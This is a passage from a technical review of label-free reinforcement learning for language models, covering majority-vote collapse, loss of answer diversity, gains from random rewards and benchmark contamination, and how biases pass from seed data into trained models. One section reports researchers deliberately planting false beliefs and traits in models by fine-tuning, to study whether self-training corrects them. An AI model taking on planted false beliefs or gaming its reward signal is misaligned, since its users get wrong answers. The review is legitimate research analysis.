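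Whether the model collapsed depended on the number of problems. He and colleagues took random subsets of DAPO-17k with between 32 and 16,384 problems and trained on each for 600 steps with majority votes. The model never collapsed with 32 or 128 problems and always collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the runs on the three smallest subsets with three random seeds and got the same result. The total amount of training was equal, but a model with 32 problems trained on each of them 600 times, while a model with 16,384 trained on most of them only once.

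Small sets stayed stable even with bad labels. The researchers picked 32 problems on which the starting model's most common answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 training steps, the most common answer was still wrong on all 32, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC had gone up.

He and colleagues think that a small set leads the model to memorize isolated answers without changing its general behaviour. The KL divergence from the starting model is consistent with this, reaching only 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. Shafayat and colleagues offer a simpler, compatible account. On a small set, the rollouts soon agree on every question, so all the advantages become zero and training stops. A large set keeps supplying questions on which the rollouts disagree, and the model could end all those disagreements at once by giving the same answer to every question.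 TTRL is stable partly because its benchmarks are small, with only 30 problems in AIME 2024.

"Stable" here means that accuracy on other problems holds up. The model still learned to give wrong answers to all 32 badly labelled problems. The protection also might not extend to loops that generate their own tasks. SeRL starts from only 500 seeds but trains on 7,500 new problems per round, well inside the range where He and colleagues saw collapse.

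### When the labels stay put

Shafayat and colleagues found that the collapse depends on the labels changing during training. They recorded the starting model's majority answers once and trained on those. The model did about as well as it did with fresh votes, and it stayed stable. Stored labels can't drift towards a single answer that the model has started giving to every question.

Rahman and colleagues tested fixed labels more harshly by replacing some of the gold labels with the most common wrong answer among 96 of the model's own responses. Such a label is roughly equivalent to a stored majority vote that is wrong. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong. Llama models got worse once half the labels were wrong, as did a Qwen model training on graph puzzles.

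Together these results suggest that the number of wrong labels doesn't explain the collapse. For Qwen in mathematics, a large, fixed share of wrong labels did less harm than labels that changed with the policy. The comparison is imperfect because the other 30% of labels in Rahman and colleagues' test were certain to be right, and voting doesn't guarantee that any labels are right. Wilson and colleagues also found a drawback to fixed votes. After 20 steps, votes from the untrained model supplied much less of the useful part of the update than votes from the current model did.

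Storing the labels also doesn't correct errors the model started with. If the initial vote is based on a misconception, the stored label repeats it on every pass. Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast regardless of how many labels were wrong, so it was learning wrong answers as readily as right ones.

Two other measures helped Shafayat and colleagues. First, they could stop training near peak accuracy using gold labels for just 1% of the DAPO problems, because accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set. Second, they trained only on the third of the problems where the starting model gave the most consistent answers. This delayed the collapse for at least three passes and gave results comparable to training with gold labels on the full set. Selecting problems this way needs no labels, but it favors questions on which the model is confidently wrong over those on which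 it is unsure.

### Which models hold up

Majority voting worked over long runs for only one of the models that Rahman and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Its developers had trained it on an extra trillion tokens of mathematics. The model improved on both mathematics and science questions. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science, then collapsed after about 500 steps. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics while its reward rose.

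He et al. saw a similar split. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, but for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, more than 80% of the rewards stayed correct throughout. Their description of the collapse as inevitable is therefore too strong, although a longer run might still have collapsed. Larger models did not last longer. Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed well before the 1.7-billion-parameter version, and an 8-billion-parameter model from another family collapsed about 40 steps before the 3-billion-parameter model from that family. R-Zero had reported the reverse in self-play, where larger models kept improving for more rounds.

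The difference between model families seems to come mostly from earlier training. Rahman and colleagues trained the Llama-3.2-3B base model further on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on 43,500 problems with written-out reasoning. Majority-vote training then produced substantial gains, but not when the fine-tuning examples contained only the final solutions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the stable model in the other study, had also learned from long reasoning traces.

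Rahman and colleagues think the important property is whether the model's reasoning supports its answer. Llama reached high rewards quickly, but a judge model often rated its correct answers as not following from the steps before them. This explanation seems plausible, though the evidence relies on an automated judge and small samples of prompts. The reasoning traces that made label-free training work for Llama all had correct final answers, so the label-free stage worked only after a stage that had used labels.

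Since better-prepared models last longer, He and colleagues propose using the time to collapse to test whether a model is worth training with gold labels. They define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards are correct. With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, seven models reached that point after 14 to 195 steps, and those that lasted longer generally gained more from gold-label training. The test used about a sixth of the tokens. It does need gold labels, although He and colleagues say it doesn't, because rewards can only be counted as correct by comparing them with the true ones. A label-free version would have to track something else, such as a sudden rise in agreement.

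### Losing the alternatives

Accuracy can improve while a model loses other ways of reaching an answer. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Evolving Language Models without Labels* by comparing pass@1 with pass@16. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with TTRL and with their own method, EVOL-RL. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@16, in percent.

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
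|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4 / 89.6 | 10.0 / 32.4 | 5.5 / 30.0 |
| TTRL on MATH-500 | 79.3 / 83.2 | 10.0 / 28.0 | 7.2 / 29.9 |
| EVOL-RL on MATH-500 | 79.8 / 93.8 | 19.0 / 43.2 | 16.1 / 41.9 |
| TTRL on AIME 2024 | 73.8 / 84.5 | 16.7 / 16.7 | 4.6 / 18.5 |
| EVOL-RL on AIME 2024 | 79.6 / 93.6 | 20.6 / 40.9 | 17.1 / 42.0 |

The 16.7 / 16.7 entry for TTRL on AIME 2024, its own training set, means that the model got 5 of the 30 problems right every time and the other 25 wrong every time. Before training, the model could find a correct answer to about a third of the problems within 16 attempts. TTRL raised the accuracy of a single response, but it also removed correct answers that a later vote might have selected.

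The loss doesn't always occur. When Zhou and colleagues used TTRL to train the 8-billion-parameter version on MATH's training problems, its pass@16 on AIME 2025 rose from 30.8% to 35.9%.

EVOL-RL keeps the majority vote but pays more for unusual reasoning. The program turns each response's reasoning into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar texts get similar lists. For response $i$, let $\bar s_i$ be its average similarity to the responses on the same side of the vote, and $m_i$ its similarity to the closest of all the other responses. Its novelty is

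$$u_i = 1-\tfrac12\left(\bar s_i+m_i\right)$$

The program rescales novelty to run from 0 to 1 on each side of the vote, which gives $\tilde u_i$, and sets the reward to

$$r_i=\begin{cases}0.5+0.5\,\tilde u_i & \text{if the answer matches the majority}\\ -1+0.5\,\tilde u_i & \text{if it does not}\\ -1 & \text{if there is no valid answer}\end{cases}$$

A majority response therefore scores between 0.5 and 1, and a minority response between −1 and −0.5. Novelty changes a response's score only within these ranges, so every minority response scores at least one point below every majority response. EVOL-RL also adds a bonus for token-level entropy and raises the upper clipping limit, so that rare responses with high rewards can gain probability faster.

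Across two model sizes, three training sets and five benchmarks, EVOL-RL beat TTRL by an average of 5.3 points in pass@1 and 11.8 in pass@16. The novelty reward explains only part of this gain. When the model trained on MATH-500, removing the novelty reward cut pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 43.2% to 27.0%. When it trained on AIME 2024, removing the entropy bonus did more damage, returning pass@1 on that benchmark to its starting level of 10.0%. The same additions helped training with gold labels, raising pass@16 on AIME 2024 by 12.7 points, so the narrowing is partly a general problem of this kind of reinforcement learning.

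Zhou and colleagues looked at questions where the majority was wrong and measured how often at least one rollout was right. Between steps 40 and 105, that share fell from 45.1% to 38.3% with TTRL but rose from 45.3% to 55.5% with EVOL-RL. Some of TTRL's drop could come from easier questions leaving the group as the vote corrected them, but the same would apply to EVOL-RL. Preserving correct minority answers gives a later vote a chance to correct the error, so it may not become permanent. However, EVOL-RL still rewards a wrong majority on every step, and a misconception can persist across many chains of reasoning that look different.

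### Gains from meaningless rewards

Some of the early gains may have nothing to do with the reward. In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when gold labels were used. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on AIME 2025.

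Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, repeated the experiment and found the same pattern. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved when they rewarded only responses that matched a *wrong* majority answer, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained little or declined. So a Qwen model's improvement on MATH-500 after majority-vote training doesn't by itself show that the votes were useful.

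Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping. If rewards are coin tosses, every response has an average advantage of zero, and the updates should cancel out over time. But GRPO usually clips each token separately, and with $\varepsilon=0.2$ the incentive to raise a token's probability ends once it is 20% above its old value. A token with a probability of 1% reaches that limit at 1.2%. A token at 90% would have to reach 108%, so the limit never applies. Clipping also limits decreases, but it does so for both tokens, so on balance likely tokens gain probability. In Qwen2.5-Math, this would strengthen an existing tendency to reason in computer code, which works well on these problems.

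If that is right, training can amplify a habit that the reward doesn't favour. But this effect can't explain all label-free gains. The default runs by He and colleagues and those by Rahman and colleagues made one update per batch, so the probability ratio stays at 1 and clipping never takes effect.

Wu and colleagues blame contamination, meaning that the benchmark problems were probably in Qwen's training data. They gave each model the first 60% of a problem's text and checked whether it could reproduce the rest word for word. The table gives the percentage of problems each model completed exactly.

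| Model | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6 | 42.2 | 20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 33.7 | 13.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems without seeing the last 40% of the question. In the same test on LiveMathBench, which appeared after the model's release, it answered 2% correctly. This is strong evidence that the model had seen many of the older problems. TTRL reported some of its largest gains on these older benchmarks.

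Low starting scores can also exaggerate the gains from training. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse when given questions in the official chat format. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's improvement from reinforcement learning only raised it to the level that the untrained model reached without that format.

To test rewards without contamination, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions, some requiring ten or more operations. Only correct rewards reliably improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. They conclude that memory, rather than mathematical strength, explains the gains from meaningless rewards. The experiment doesn't quite establish that, because long calculations with decimal answers differ from competition problems in more than their novelty. A model might have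 a good method for competition problems but use it only some of the time. Training with random rewards could make it use that method more often, but may not improve careful arithmetic as easily.

Later work tends to support this broader explanation but doesn't settle the matter. *Checking the Checkers* describes a study which found that the clipping effect is too small to provide a learning signal and that models outside the Qwen family can also gain from random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards with clipping mainly change the entropy of the model's output. It also argues that its training questions are uncontaminated because their source datasets aren't among those listed for Qwen2.5-Math. But Wu and colleagues' evidence of contamination concerns the test questions, which could be contaminated even if the training questions aren't.

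*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used strings of random tokens as training questions and set the rewards by coin toss. In OLMo-2, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the random tokens. Neither the questions nor the rewards could have taught these models mathematics, so the instruction must have drawn out behaviour they already had, which some of the random updates then reinforced.

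Majority votes do seem to add something beyond this. Neither memory nor random rewards easily explains TTRL's large gain on MATH-500 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Wilson and colleagues also found that votes pushed several models in nearly the same direction as gold labels, which a random reward doesn't do. But for Qwen2.5 models on the older benchmarks, the size of the gain is weak evidence of the reward's quality unless the researchers also ran the same training with random rewards.

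### Why accuracy is a poor detector of bias

All these experiments measure accuracy, nearly always in mathematics. The habit of answering 0 was easy to notice because it ruined the score. A narrower bias could grow a great deal while the score rose. For example, a model might correct hundreds of arithmetic slips while becoming certain that adding 20% undoes a 20% discount. The score wouldn't reflect a change in the model's social or political leanings.

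A pattern in DAPO-17k can influence the answers a model learns. But because the questions are fixed, the pattern can't become more common among them, whereas the shop problems could in SeRL's loop. To find out whether a particular bias grows, an experimenter has to identify it before training, run the loop, and then measure it separately from accuracy.

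## Experiments that follow a bias from the seed data into the model

A bias in the seed data reaches the model's answers in two steps. The model reproduces the bias in the tasks it writes, and training on those tasks changes how it answers. Researchers have measured each step separately, and others have followed biases through long chains of models trained on one another's outputs. Nobody appears to have measured the whole path in label-free reinforcement learning.

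### From seeds to generated tasks

Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, measured how seeds change the tasks a model writes. Their seeds were 175 tasks from Self-Instruct, an early method in which a model expands a small pool of human-written instructions. They collected 1,000 generated queries under each of several conditions, some with seeds and some without, and turned every text into an embedding to compare the sets.

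To measure variety, they used the Vendi score. Let $K$ be the table of similarities between every pair of $n$ texts, with 1 for a text compared with itself, and let $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ be the eigenvalues of $K/n$, which add up to 1. The score is

$$V=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

It measures the effective number of different kinds of text in a set. A set of identical texts scores 1, and a set of $n$ completely unrelated texts scores $n$. A set split evenly between two unrelated kinds scores 2, but if one kind makes up 90% of the set, the score is only 1.38.

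Without seeds, different models wrote noticeably different queries. DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.5 wrote the most varied ones, scoring 12.0 and 11.1 for variety. With seeds, the queries became more similar to the seed pool and, in most cases, more varied than unseeded ones. Prompting with the whole dataset gave the highest score, 29.1, compared with 20.0 for the seeds themselves. This comparison slightly favours the generated queries, because a set of 1,000 texts is more likely to include rare kinds than a set of 175.

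Seeds therefore steer a model without necessarily reducing the variety of what it writes, and a loop without seeds may produce even less variety. But varied problems can still share a strong bias. A thousand problems about cooking, physics and law could all have whole-number answers, and a score based on similarity of meaning would probably not detect it. The experiment also covers only one round of writing, with no training, and a small shift could compound in a loop such as SeRL's. Yu and colleagues call detecting seed-induced amplification an open challenge.

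### Planting a misreading

Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on what training does to known errors, in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base to misread two phrases, then followed the errors through a training loop. The model learned to read "at most $n$" as "fewer than $n$", and to count from zero when finding "the $k$-th smallest", so that the 2nd smallest of 3, 5 and 8 was 8. The weak version of the fine-tuning used a fifth as many examples as the strong version. The model gave the misreading's answer to 92% of test questions about "at most" after the strong version and 75% after the weak one. It learned the other misreading almost completely in both versions.

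A round of the loop then ran as follows:

1. The model received 3,000 requests, each naming a topic. For each it wrote a one-sentence task description, a program to carry it out, and a specific input. About 15% of the requests concerned each misreading.
2. The researchers computed an answer key.
3. The same model answered each task eight times, seeing the description and the input but not the program.
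4. A difficulty band kept the tasks on which one to seven of the eight answers matched the key.
5. The model trained on up to two matching solutions per task.

This is expert iteration, which imitates successful responses and ignores failed ones, so it is not quite reinforcement learning, but it has the same proposer, solver, answer key and difficulty band.

Suppose a task asks how many of the prices 4, 7, 9 and 12 are at most 9. The right answer is 3, and the misreading gives 2. The loop can correct the model directly only if three conditions hold. First, the model must write a task like this one, where the misreading gives a wrong answer. Second, the answer key must be 3, because training rewards the misreading if the key is 2. Third, the solver must answer 3 at least once in eight attempts, or the band discards the task.

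### Running the code doesn't check what the task meant

Chauhan and colleagues varied the source of the key. In one version, Python produced the key by running the program that the model had written along with the task. In another, Python ran a program that the model from before planting had written for the same description. A control group never trained on tasks about either misreading. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the "at most" test questions after three rounds.

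| Run | Before the loop | Key from the model's own program | Key from the unplanted model's program | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong planting, run 1 | 3 | 0 | 58 | 2 |
| Strong planting, run 2 | 3 | 1 | 28 | 2 |
| Weak planting, run 1 | 5 | 2 | 23 | 4 |
| Weak planting, run 2 | 5 | 3 | 29 | 4 |

Running the model's own program never helped, because the program contained the misreading. In the three rounds that the researchers audited, it produced the fewer-than count on all 1,302 tasks that they could check. They acknowledge that this result was nearly guaranteed, since the planting had taught the model to write such programs. The other key's success is also a best case, because the key came from a model known not to have the error. A developer who doesn't know which errors to look for can't choose a teacher that way.

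In the runs with the model's own key, the loop strengthened a weakly planted error. The share of answers that followed the misreading rose from 75% to 83% in one run and 88% in the other, while in the control group it fell to 61% and 71%. Chauhan and colleagues attribute the rise to fewer counting slips, not to the model abandoning the correct reading, which it had hardly used to begin with. He and colleagues' theory predicts this sharpening.

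After strong planting, the same training reduced the misreading from about 92% to 81%, but other wrong answers replaced it. The difficulty band may explain part of the difference from weak planting. If the model gives the misreading's answer in all eight attempts, every attempt matches the model's own answer key, so the band excludes the task. In the first round, 22 "at most" tasks entered training after strong planting and 90 after weak planting. An error may therefore grow most when the model makes it often but not always.

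Running code works much better against errors about how code behaves. The base model often answered that Python rounds 54.5 to 55, but Python rounds such ties to the nearest even number, which gives 54. Training with keys obtained by running the code cut this error from about 61% of answers to 4% in both runs, compared with 37% and 56% in the controls. When the key was instead the output that the model predicted for its own program, the error ended at 67% in one run and 42% in the other. Those predictions were a mixture of right answers, the expected error and unrelated mistakes, so they didn't consistently push the model toward or away from the error.

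A third error, which nobody was trying to correct, became more common. The model sometimes answered as if Python could convert the text "3.0" directly to an integer, which fails. The rate of this error rose from 14% to between 19% and 38% in every version of the training on Python errors. The cause is unknown, and the researchers noticed the increase only because they had a test for the error.

### Errors that the difficulty band protects

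A correct key is no use if the solver never reaches it. If each of eight answers independently matches the key with probability $q$, a task enters training with probability

$$1-(1-q)^8-q^8$$

At $q=0.10$ this is 57%, but at $q=0.01$ it is only 8%.

The misreading of "the $k$-th smallest" was in that position. In the first round after strong planting, the unplanted model's programs gave the right key on 395 of the 428 tasks that could be checked, but only one task passed the band. After six rounds, the model still gave the misreading's answer 96% of the time. The misreading of "at most" was slightly less entrenched, and each correction let more tasks through. In the most successful run, 9 tasks passed the band in the first round, then 38, 76 and 114, and accuracy reached 88% after six rounds.

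However, the number admitted at the start did not predict how quickly a run would improve. The run that began with 9 improved fastest of the four. In another experiment, the "$k$-th smallest" error began to decline after the model had trained on only eight relevant tasks, then fell to 61%. Chauhan and colleagues could not explain why. The band makes correcting a firmly held error slow and unreliable, but not impossible.

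### The correction brings a new error

As the model recovered from the "at most" misreading, it began to count prices above the limit. When asked for prices of at most 16, it would include 17. This error appeared on lists that did not contain the limit, where the old misreading had given the right answer. On these lists, the share of answers that were too high rose from 7% to 46% over six rounds in the most successful run. When the model gave its single most likely answer, the number correct fell from 37 to 23 out of 50. The repair looked almost complete on the questions that the misreading had got wrong, so testing only those would have missed the new error.

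One likely cause is that the limit almost always appeared in the list. Of 10,924 "at most" tasks written in the runs with the unplanted model's key, only 4 had a list without it. Every correction therefore meant counting one more value, which fits both the true rule and a rule of counting up to the nearest value at or above the limit. The solutions may also have contributed, because the loop selected them by final answer alone. Of those the researchers could analyse, 11% listed a value above the limit and still reached the right total.

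Something similar happened with remainders. Python gives 0 for −90 % 9, but after training with executed keys, the model answered 9 to questions of this kind about a third of the time, up from 10%. This error also became somewhat more common in a control run, so the corrections can't be its only cause.

### A pattern nobody meant to plant

The missing lists can be traced to the planting examples. When Chauhan and colleagues wrote these examples for "at most", they always took the limit from the list, and the model copied this incidental feature along with the misreading. They then asked for tasks whose lists omit the limit, using topics such as counting items within a budget that no item costs exactly. The planted model still included the limit in the list in all 2,061 tasks that they could check. The unplanted model omitted it in 27% of its tasks on those topics, and in 53% on the ordinary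 "at most" topics.

This is the clearest demonstration so far that an accidental pattern in a small seed set can pass into the tasks a model writes and survive both further training and a direct request to change it. The pattern was already in every example, so the result shows that it can persist, not that it can grow.

The model often responded to the request by changing the task description instead of the list, adding a clause such as "the cap value itself does not count". That clause makes the fewer-than count correct, so even a key from an independent program matches the misreading. The unplanted model also added such clauses, so the habit did not come from the planting. The researchers had used agreement between the two keys to identify the missing cases, so they mistakenly trained one run on dozens of these tasks per round. No one has tested whether genuine examples of the missing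 case would have prevented the new error.

These results all come from one small model, and the size of the effects varied widely between runs. The experiments on misreadings used at most a few hundred training examples per round. The researchers also introduced the errors by fine-tuning the model, whereas seeds in a loop like SeRL's first influence the model through its prompt.

### Why chains of models drift towards their prior

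The loop ran for three to six rounds. Research on *iterated learning* considers what happens over many more. Cognitive scientists developed it to explain how languages change as each generation learns from the last. A learner begins with a prior $P_0(h)$, its initial belief in each hypothesis $h$, sees data $d$ from its predecessor, and updates to

$$P(h\mid d)\propto P(d\mid h)\,P_0(h)$$

It then produces data for the next learner, who starts from the same prior.

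Suppose each learner sees one mathematics problem and has to decide whether it came from set A, where 80% of problems have whole-number answers, or set B, where 20% do. Each learner starts with a 60% prior probability that the set is A. It updates that probability after seeing the problem, picks A or B at random according to the updated probabilities, and writes one problem to match its choice. The table shows the chance that a learner picks A.

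| Generation | Seeds from set A | Seeds from set B |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 74% | 39% |
| 2 | 65% | 53% |
| 3 | 62% | 57% |
| 4 | 61% | 59% |

Both chains approach 60%, the prior. The seeds soon stop mattering, because every learner adds the same preference and passes on only a limited amount of data. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) describes this convergence as a way to discover a learner's prior, but warns that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners.

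If learners always choose the most probable hypothesis, a chain can favor a hypothesis more strongly than the prior does. With a prior of 90% for A, a learner chooses A even after seeing a problem that points to B, so every generation settles on A and its share rises from 90% to 100%. In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) prove that such chains end at a peak of the prior. The result needs more conditions than they state. With a prior of 60% for A, for example, a learner follows the one problem it sees, and the chain keeps switching between A and B.

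### What happened with language models

Ren and colleagues first tested the idea without training, by showing a model its own earlier outputs in the prompt. In one experiment, the model invented acronyms, starting from a seed set of 20 examples. Some of these were "easy", meaning that the acronym was also a common English word. The table shows the percentage of easy acronyms at the end of the chain for each percentage in the seed set.

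| Examples shown to the model | 10% easy seeds | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its latest outputs | 43.8 | 93.5 | 92.5 | 97.5 | 96.3 |
| A random choice from seeds and all outputs | 91.3 | 60.0 | 96.3 | 88.7 | 82.5 |
| Only hard acronyms | 21.9 | 25.0 | 45.0 | 33.8 | 50.0 |

The model's preference for common words came to dominate in nearly every case, even when only a fifth of the seeds were easy. Keeping the seeds among the possible examples, as SeRL does, did not prevent this. Removing the kind of example the model favoured limited the preference, but required knowing which kind that was.

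In another experiment, the model had to work out which objects switched on a light. Ren and colleagues renamed one object "screen" and added an instruction to turn off the screen afterwards, which made the model more likely to think that the screen kept the light off. When the examples gave only weak evidence, the model became nearly certain of this at five of the six strengths of suggestion they tried. They then had the model check each proposed rule against the original eight examples, with a program supplying the true results. For an older version of GPT-3.5, the number of examples that the final rule explained rose from 4.8 to 7.7, but the share of final rules that contained the bias also rose, from 70% to 80%. Checking against the examples could not remove the bias because the examples were compatible with it.

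Their only training experiment used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred response more probable relative to a rejected one. A Llama-2-7B model repeatedly generated responses, a second model acted as judge and ranked them for helpfulness, and the responses grew longer over the rounds. Telling the judge to prefer concise answers slowed the growth. The judge's own preference for longer responses could therefore explain much of the growth, so the experiment is weaker evidence about the trained model's prior.

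*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) compared two seed sets of 50,000 passages, one of natural text and one artificially regular, over ten generations of fine-tuning. It measured how closely sentences with similar meanings resembled each other in form. This measure fell from 0.41 to 0.31 for the natural set and from 0.52 to 0.33 for the regular set, so most of the initial difference disappeared. The rarest quarter of constructions kept 32% of its original variety, against 88% for the most common quarter.

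In that experiment, each generation fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model, which pulled every generation towards the same prior. Label-free reinforcement learning usually continues from the model it has just updated, so the prior changes too. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They planted seven traits, including superstitious optimism and pessimism about Nvidia's shares, then trained successive models on their predecessors' outputs. They counted a trait as amplified if it rose by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale by the fourth cycle or later.

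When every cycle of ordinary fine-tuning began from the original model, traits mostly held steady or faded. Training on generated documents amplified them in only 12 of 270 runs. With chat responses, amplification was so fragile that using 26 seed examples instead of 24 made a trait fade instead of grow. Models that amplified a trait tended to become less coherent, and one eventually wrote almost nothing but lucky emojis.

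DPO, by contrast, trained the model to favor the latest model's responses over the original model's. When each cycle continued from the last model, traits grew reliably over a wide range of settings and the text stayed mostly coherent. Restarting each cycle from the original model removed nearly all of the growth.

Like the continual version, GRPO keeps the updated weights and makes some responses more likely and others less likely. But the DPO training rewarded the trait directly, because the preferred response came from the model that had more of it. A majority vote on a mathematics problem would strengthen superstitious optimism only if optimistic responses reached the majority answer more often than other responses did. These experiments make compounding plausible for a bias that affects the reward, but give less reason to expect it for a bias that doesn't.

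### The experiment that is missing

As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have varied the bias in a seed set, run several rounds of label-free reinforcement learning from each version, and measured the bias afterwards. Some work on gender bias comes close. *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025) followed different levels of seed bias through three generations of synthetic instructions, but did not use reinforcement learning. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that gaps between groups widened over several rounds of training. But each round mixed in biased synthetic data, so the result doesn't show how a bias present only at the start would change.

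SeRL's published setup could fill the gap with little change. Researchers could prepare several sets of 500 seeds that differ only in the share of shop problems and train a model from each. After every round, they would record how many generated problems involve shops and how often the model makes the discount error in shop problems and in other problems. If the final levels rose with the share of shop problems in the seeds, the loop would be passing the bias on, whereas similar final levels across all runs would mean that the model's prior was the stronger influence. A parallel run with a frozen proposer would separate changes in the questions from changes in the answers.

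## Social, political and safety-related biases in self-training

Accuracy scores don't reveal political leanings, stereotypes or a readiness to help with dangerous requests. Most studies that tested for these biases either fine-tuned a model repeatedly on its own text or only had it grade its own work, without reinforcement learning. Since 2025, though, at least two groups have measured how label-free reinforcement learning changes a model's responses to unsafe requests.

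### Political leaning over ten generations of fine-tuning

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, fine-tuned GPT-2, a small, old language model, on 1,518 American political news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote the next 64 tokens for every 64-token block in these articles, producing a synthetic dataset of the same size. They trained the next generation on that dataset, and so on for ten generations, without using a reward. A separate classifier judged the political leaning of each synthetic article.

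Before any fine-tuning, the classifier labelled 46.8% of GPT-2's articles right-leaning and only about 5% left-leaning. Fine-tuning on the balanced set raised the right-leaning share to 53.7%. The share reached 67.6% by the sixth generation and then levelled off. Text quality fell over the same period, and by the tenth generation the articles were largely incoherent. Because the classifier was trained on coherent articles, part of the rise could come from how it labels degraded text.

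When Wang and colleagues kept 10% of the real articles in every round, quality held up and the right-leaning share ended at 41.9%, lower than before any training. When they kept all the earlier training sets, the share ended at 42.7%. In this experiment, the remedies for collapse also stopped the bias from growing.

The paper's claim that bias can grow without collapse depends on another run, which started from centrist articles only. With 10% of the real articles kept, the text stayed coherent, but the centrist share of the output rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. All the real articles were centrist, so the model may just have been moving closer to its seed data. The result is still relevant to a loop like SeRL's, which keeps showing the model its seeds, because real data can stop a model from drifting away from the seeds but won't correct a bias in them.

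A simulation in the same paper is a closer match to label-free reinforcement learning, even though it contains no language model. It follows a probability distribution over numbers $x$ between 0 and 1. The pretrained distribution leans towards 1, with a density proportional to $x^2(1-x)$. The fine-tuning data are balanced, with a density proportional to $x(1-x)$. Each round fits a new distribution to samples from the last one, but gives more weight to samples that the last model considered likely. If the weight is the density itself, the successive densities are proportional to

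$$x^3(1-x)^2,\quad x^6(1-x)^4,\quad x^{12}(1-x)^8,\ \dots$$

These distributions all peak at 0.6. The average rises from 0.50 in the balanced data to 0.57, 0.58 and 0.59, and the spread keeps shrinking. Wang and colleagues saw this drift towards 0.6 in their simulation, but not when they weighted every sample equally. Weighting an output by its own probability is a form of the sharpening that He and colleagues describe, and here it turns a mild preference into near-certainty. The GPT-2 runs were similar in that the model generated text deterministically instead of sampling among alternatives.

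Wang and colleagues also looked inside the network for separate causes of the changes in leaning and text quality. Across 66 fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, the weights of 3,243 of the 9,216 neurons they examined correlated with the change in leaning, and those of 1,033 with the change in text quality. The two groups shared 389 neurons, close to the roughly 364 expected if the groups were unrelated. This is consistent with separate causes, although correlations can't establish what any of these neurons does.

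### A mixed result for gender stereotypes

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that when models train on synthetic data, each round compounds the biases of the previous one. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested this with continued pretraining, again without a reward. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 human-written biographies of people in 28 professions, then on biographies that the model wrote itself, for five rounds. In some runs the model continued the openings of real biographies, and in others it wrote new ones after seeing three real examples.

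The researchers' main measure is a gap in accuracy. The model reads a biography and chooses between two professions, such as nurse and physician. For each profession, they subtract the model's accuracy on women's biographies from its accuracy on men's, then average the squares of these differences. They also use CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model gives the more stereotyped of two similar sentences a higher probability. A model with no preference would score 50%. The table gives values before the synthetic rounds and after the fifth.

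| Training run | Accuracy gap (highest value) | Stereotyped sentence preferred, % | MMLU accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model throughout, real openings | 13.2 → 19.4 (20.4) | 57.8 → 55.6 | 42.1 → 32.1 |
| Same model throughout, three examples | 13.2 → 13.5 (18.8) | 57.8 → 58.8 | 42.1 → 24.6 |
| Restarted each round, real openings | 13.2 → 17.9 (18.3) | 57.8 → 56.3 | 42.1 → 39.1 |
| Restarted each round, three examples | 13.2 → 18.9 (19.7) | 57.8 → 61.6 | 42.1 → 37.3 |

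MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%. After one round of synthetic data, the accuracy gap had widened in all four runs, while MMLU scores had hardly changed. This supports the paper's warning that bias can grow before general ability visibly declines. The gap did not widen steadily in later rounds. In one run it returned almost to its starting value, perhaps because the model had become too poor at the task to treat men and women very differently. The preference for stereotyped sentences showed no consistent trend. Human-written text can widen the gap too, since training on the real biographies had already raised it from 10.3 to 13.2.

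These results are less alarming than the survey's general statement and broadly match those of Roe and colleagues, who found that most planted traits held steady or faded under repeated fine-tuning.

### Models that overrate their own text

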